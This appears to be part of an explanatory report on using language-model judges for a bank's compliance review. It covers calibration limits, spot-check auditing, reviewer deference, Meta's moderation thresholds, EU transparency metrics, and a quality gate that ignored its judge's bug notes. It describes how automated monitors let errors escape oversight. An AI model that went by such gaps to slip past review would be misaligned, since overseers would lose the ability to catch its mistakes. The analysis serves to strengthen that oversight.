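The sets contained the right outcome for 91% of patients under the second rule, as guaranteed. Adjusting the scores more than halved the doctors' workload, but the system then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The adjustment isn't always the cause of such releases, since with a second model, based on scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died whether or not the scores were adjusted.

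Separate thresholds address the problem because one of the limits then applies to deaths alone. That limit still holds if the death rate changes, as long as the patients who die resemble those who died in the calibration set. But a 10% limit requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set. With fewer, every prediction set includes "dies", and the system can release nobody. On average, seven of the 31 calibration patients died.

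Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the heavy review load to this shortage. But more data helped only a little. With 61 calibration patients, nearly every split had at least nine deaths, yet doctors still reviewed 85% of patients. The model's scores probably didn't separate the two outcomes well enough to release many patients from review safely.

The bank would also need at least nine labelled violations for a 10% limit on missed violations, and 99 for a 1% limit. If 0.5% of replies are violations, the bank would need to label about 1,800 randomly chosen replies to find nine.

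Another response to change is to keep recalibrating. Kotte tested a cut-off that was adjusted after each result, on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. When the data changed gradually, the error rate exceeded the limit 4% of the time, down from 60% without updating. When the cut-off was applied to a different dataset, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests, with or without updating. The model's overall error rate in those tests was above the limit, so meeting the limit required referring many cases. A separate monitor, which withheld answers until it had enough evidence, certified none of the 16. As printed, Kotte's rule lowers the cut-off after an error, which would accept more answers. If the experiments did the same, they may understate what updating can achieve.

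### Spot checks on confident verdicts

If people see only the cases the judge refers, nobody finds out about its confident errors. Reviewers' labels will also come only from uncertain cases, so they can't show whether the cut-off still works. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) therefore send reviewers every verdict below the cut-off and a random share of the others.

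Suppose reviewers spot-check a random 5% of the verdicts that would otherwise skip review, and at most 10% of all errors should escape review. Each error found in a spot check represents 20 errors, so it raises the cut-off by 17 small steps. Each error found among the uncertain verdicts lowers the cut-off by a tenth of a step. These adjustments cancel out on average when 10% of errors escape.

This limit applies to a share of the errors, so a low base rate alone can't satisfy it. It holds even if the cases change or the scores are poor, but only over many errors. With $\eta$ for the size of a step, $\gamma$ for the random share and $n$ for the expected number of errors, the gap between the target and the expected share that escapes is at most

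$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n}$$

With steps of 0.1 and a 5% random share, the gap is at most 30 divided by the number of errors. The bank's judge from the earlier example makes 204 errors in 10,000 replies, including 199 false flags and five missed violations. Reviewing every flag would catch 97.5% of the errors but none of the missed violations. The bank could count only missed violations as errors, but there are only five, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

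Spot checks are also slow to find rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five missed violations, the bank would have to check about 45% of the 9,756 unflagged replies.

### The people who receive the hard cases

None of these guarantees covers mistakes by the reviewer. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer corrects every error, and the other methods' guarantees don't apply to referred cases. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of 600 chat comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators gave the majority answer on the cases the system accepted, compared with 82% on the cases it referred. If annotators had answered at random, the average would have been 75% with three annotators and 69% with five, so people were quite divided on the referred cases.

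If the judge decides 60% of cases with a 10% error rate, and a single reviewer disagrees with the majority on 18% of the rest, about 13% of all decisions will differ from the majority's. The bank could ask several officers to decide each referred reply, but that would cost several times as much.

Reviewers may also defer to the judge. In Gibbs and colleagues' setup, the reviewer sees the proposed decision and accepts or corrects it. The bank could hide the judge's verdict on a random half of the referred replies and check whether officers agree with the judge less often on that half. If they do, their labels will make the judge look more accurate than it is, and a cut-off chosen on those labels will be too low.

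The workload depends mainly on the error limit. At the coverage the cascade achieved on summaries, about 4,400 of 10,000 cases would go to people at a 90% target and 7,100 at 95%. Better confidence scores reduce the number of referrals, as UniGuard's calibration training did. The bank should also count the flags that officers read before acting, as the cancer audit did, because reading a flag takes an officer's time even when the judge is confident.

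## Records from deployed moderation and compliance systems

The bank could also learn from companies that already enforce written rules automatically. Social media platforms publish the most about their systems, partly because European law requires it. Much of their enforcement still relies on older classifiers, so only some of the records they publish concern language models.

### Meta's higher threshold for removals

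In January 2025, Meta announced that it would tolerate more borderline content in order to make fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals, excluding large spam attacks, may have been wrong. Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases it also required several layers of review before removing content. It began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations.

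Meta didn't publish the old or new thresholds, but its later reports give some results:

| Period | Mistakes | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, as a share of views |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals may be wrong | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | higher, no figure in the summary |
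| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | similar, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a 75% cut in the number of mistakes. If Meta had kept removing as much content as before, an error rate of 10–20% would have dropped to 2.5–5%. The first global error rate, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), was about 10%. The United States may have improved more than other countries, but Meta also took action on less content. SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it looked for fewer violations.

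Violent content rose in the second quarter of 2025, as one would expect from a higher threshold, and Meta attributed the rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The later figures are harder to interpret because Meta changed how it trains the reviewers who label its samples and then, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), began using AI tools to help measure violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. The series therefore can't show how many extra violations the higher thresholds let through.

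Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates precision by having people label samples of removed posts. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third decides if they disagree. This measures wrong removals but not missed violations, and it gives only an average. If Facebook removed 800 posts that each had a 0.97 probability of breaking a rule and 200 that each had a 0.67 probability, overall precision would be 91%, but a third of the 200 removals nearest the threshold would be wrong.

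Meta also reported that less than 0.1% of all posts in the third quarter of 2025 were wrongly removed. This is compatible with one removal in ten being wrong, because the company removed less than 1% of posts. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

### Language models in the review queue

Meta first used language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. This resembles the selective rules in the previous section, since posts confidently judged compliant skipped review. Meta doesn't say what level of confidence it required or how many violations it cleared by mistake.

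In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to move a task to language models only after they have consistently beaten its existing systems in tests. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Citing the *Financial Times*, Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that language models had replaced reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

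Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of cases, the models would be wrong on 8.7%. The models learned from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, so they may repeat reviewers' common mistakes. At Pinterest, by contrast, a panel of three models scored slightly below a trained reviewer. Meta's published results don't show whether its models' confidence matches their accuracy.

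Some mistakes do most of their harm before anyone can correct them. On 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, and restored it that afternoon after about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity, then said its security systems had detected an automated tool reading profiles. The system judged the account's behaviour rather than its posts, and Wallace doesn't say that a language model made the judgment.

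Meta told Brazil's electoral court that if a presidential campaign's advertising account was automatically restricted, a person would review the restriction within two hours. The bank could set a similar time limit for human review in cases where delay is costly, however confident the language-model judge is.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a reasoning model that applies a written policy to content. The company warned at release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the model on a particular policy, and that reasoning about every item is slow and expensive. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which items its reasoning model examines.

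When a classifier selects which content a reasoning model reviews, the classifier's threshold limits how many violations the system can catch. If the classifier forwards 80% of violations and the reasoning model recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 72%. OpenAI's accuracy and F1 figures for gpt-oss-safeguard evaluate its labels, so they don't show whether a confidence score would be calibrated.

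### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's law on online platforms. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces its Articles 15 and 20. Article 15 requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints about moderation, and platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone. It doesn't require a person to be involved before a removal.

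The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the accuracy, precision and recall that eight platforms reported. If the three figures describe the same cases, they also determine the share of those cases that were violations. With $A$ for accuracy, $p$ for precision and $r$ for recall:

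$$\pi=\frac{1-A}{1-2r+r/p}$$

The numerator is the share of cases decided wrongly, and the denominator is the number of errors, of both kinds, per violation. The last column applies this formula to five of the platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
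| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

Facebook's automated systems missed nearly half of violations, yet their accuracy rounds to 100% because almost all the cases were compliant. YouTube's accuracy would have been the same, to two decimal places of a percent, if it had flagged nothing. Its recall is so low that YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way. Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe one set of cases, because that precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89.6%, which is higher than the reported figure. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different systems or countries.

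Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. These percentages match TikTok's "recall" and "precision". Its recall therefore seems to be the share of known violations that automation handled, which excludes the undetected violations that recall would normally count.

According to Shopifreaks (2026), TikTok's latest report shows that the company removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If 2.4% of those automated removals were wrong, as in the previous six months, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but the later drop to 91.8% coincided with the new template, so much of it may come from a change in definition.

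Even precision can differ between reports from the same company. Facebook's precision was 96% in the European report but just over 90% in Meta's global figure for the third quarter of the same period. The first figure covers automated moderation, while the second also includes reviewers' decisions and other regions. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their individual decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database.

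### What appeals can show

The European Commission says platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. This rate can differ from the error rate among all decisions, because users may appeal wrong decisions more often than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrong removals and 10% of the correct ones, the platform receives 130 appeals. It should grant 40 of them, or 31%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

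Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that willingness to appeal varies between people and groups, so appeals can't replace a labelled sample. They can still reveal a change. When Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, the number of appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals rose too.

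Disputes that reach outside bodies are an even smaller and less typical group. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Difficult appeal procedures also hide errors. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

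Individual cases can show how a mistake happened. In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2021), the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's content decisions, examined an automated system's removal of a Brazilian user's cancer-awareness post from Instagram. The rules allowed nudity for that purpose, and the picture included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. The system missed context that decided the case, as the bank's judge does when it overlooks an earlier message.

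In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer had wrongly added an image to Meta's database of forbidden pictures, and Meta's software then automatically removed posts that matched it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Board took up the case. The bank could avoid repeating an error in this way by searching for similar replies whenever an officer overturns a flag, and correcting the rule or label that caused the flag.

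In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect that Meta's move to language models might reduce wrongful removals, but urged the company to publish its test results and accept independent oversight. Appeals alone can't provide such a check because they seldom reveal missed violations.

### A quality gate that reported no defects

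*Catching One in Five* compares an automated check with a full human review of the same conversations. The company Lumivate had built an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. Lumivate's software generated test conversations of five to nine customer messages, and a language-model judge scored each conversation on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intention, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its service. The judge could also describe a suspected bug in a free-text note.

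A separate gate decided whether each conversation passed. In the first batch, reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them (22%). With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. Pooling batches gave a rate of about 18%, which the title rounds to "one in five". In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

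This gate reported zero failures in 100 conversations, but it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and ignored the judge's scores. It could have reported zero however many orders were wrong, so the result doesn't support the usual inference that the defect rate is below about 4%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate either, since it gives an estimate of zero or less when nothing is flagged.

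The judge recorded many more problems than the gate reported. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a bug note on 125, and 114 of the notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because it had no category for such problems. None of the notes made a conversation fail. The 20% recall in the paper's title therefore mostly reflects the gate. The judge's own recall is unknown because nobody checked every note against the human findings.

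Many of the defects depended on several messages. In one scenario, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To assess the agent's response, a judge had to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. This agrees with the checklist experiments, in which judges often missed violations when their questions left out part of the rule.

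Recall may differ for real customers because the software deliberately generated many difficult orders. Human review was also imperfect. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common.

Benchmarking the judge's verdicts would not have shown that the gate ignored them. The bank can test for this fault by sending replies with known violations through the whole system and checking that each one is held back or reaches an officer.
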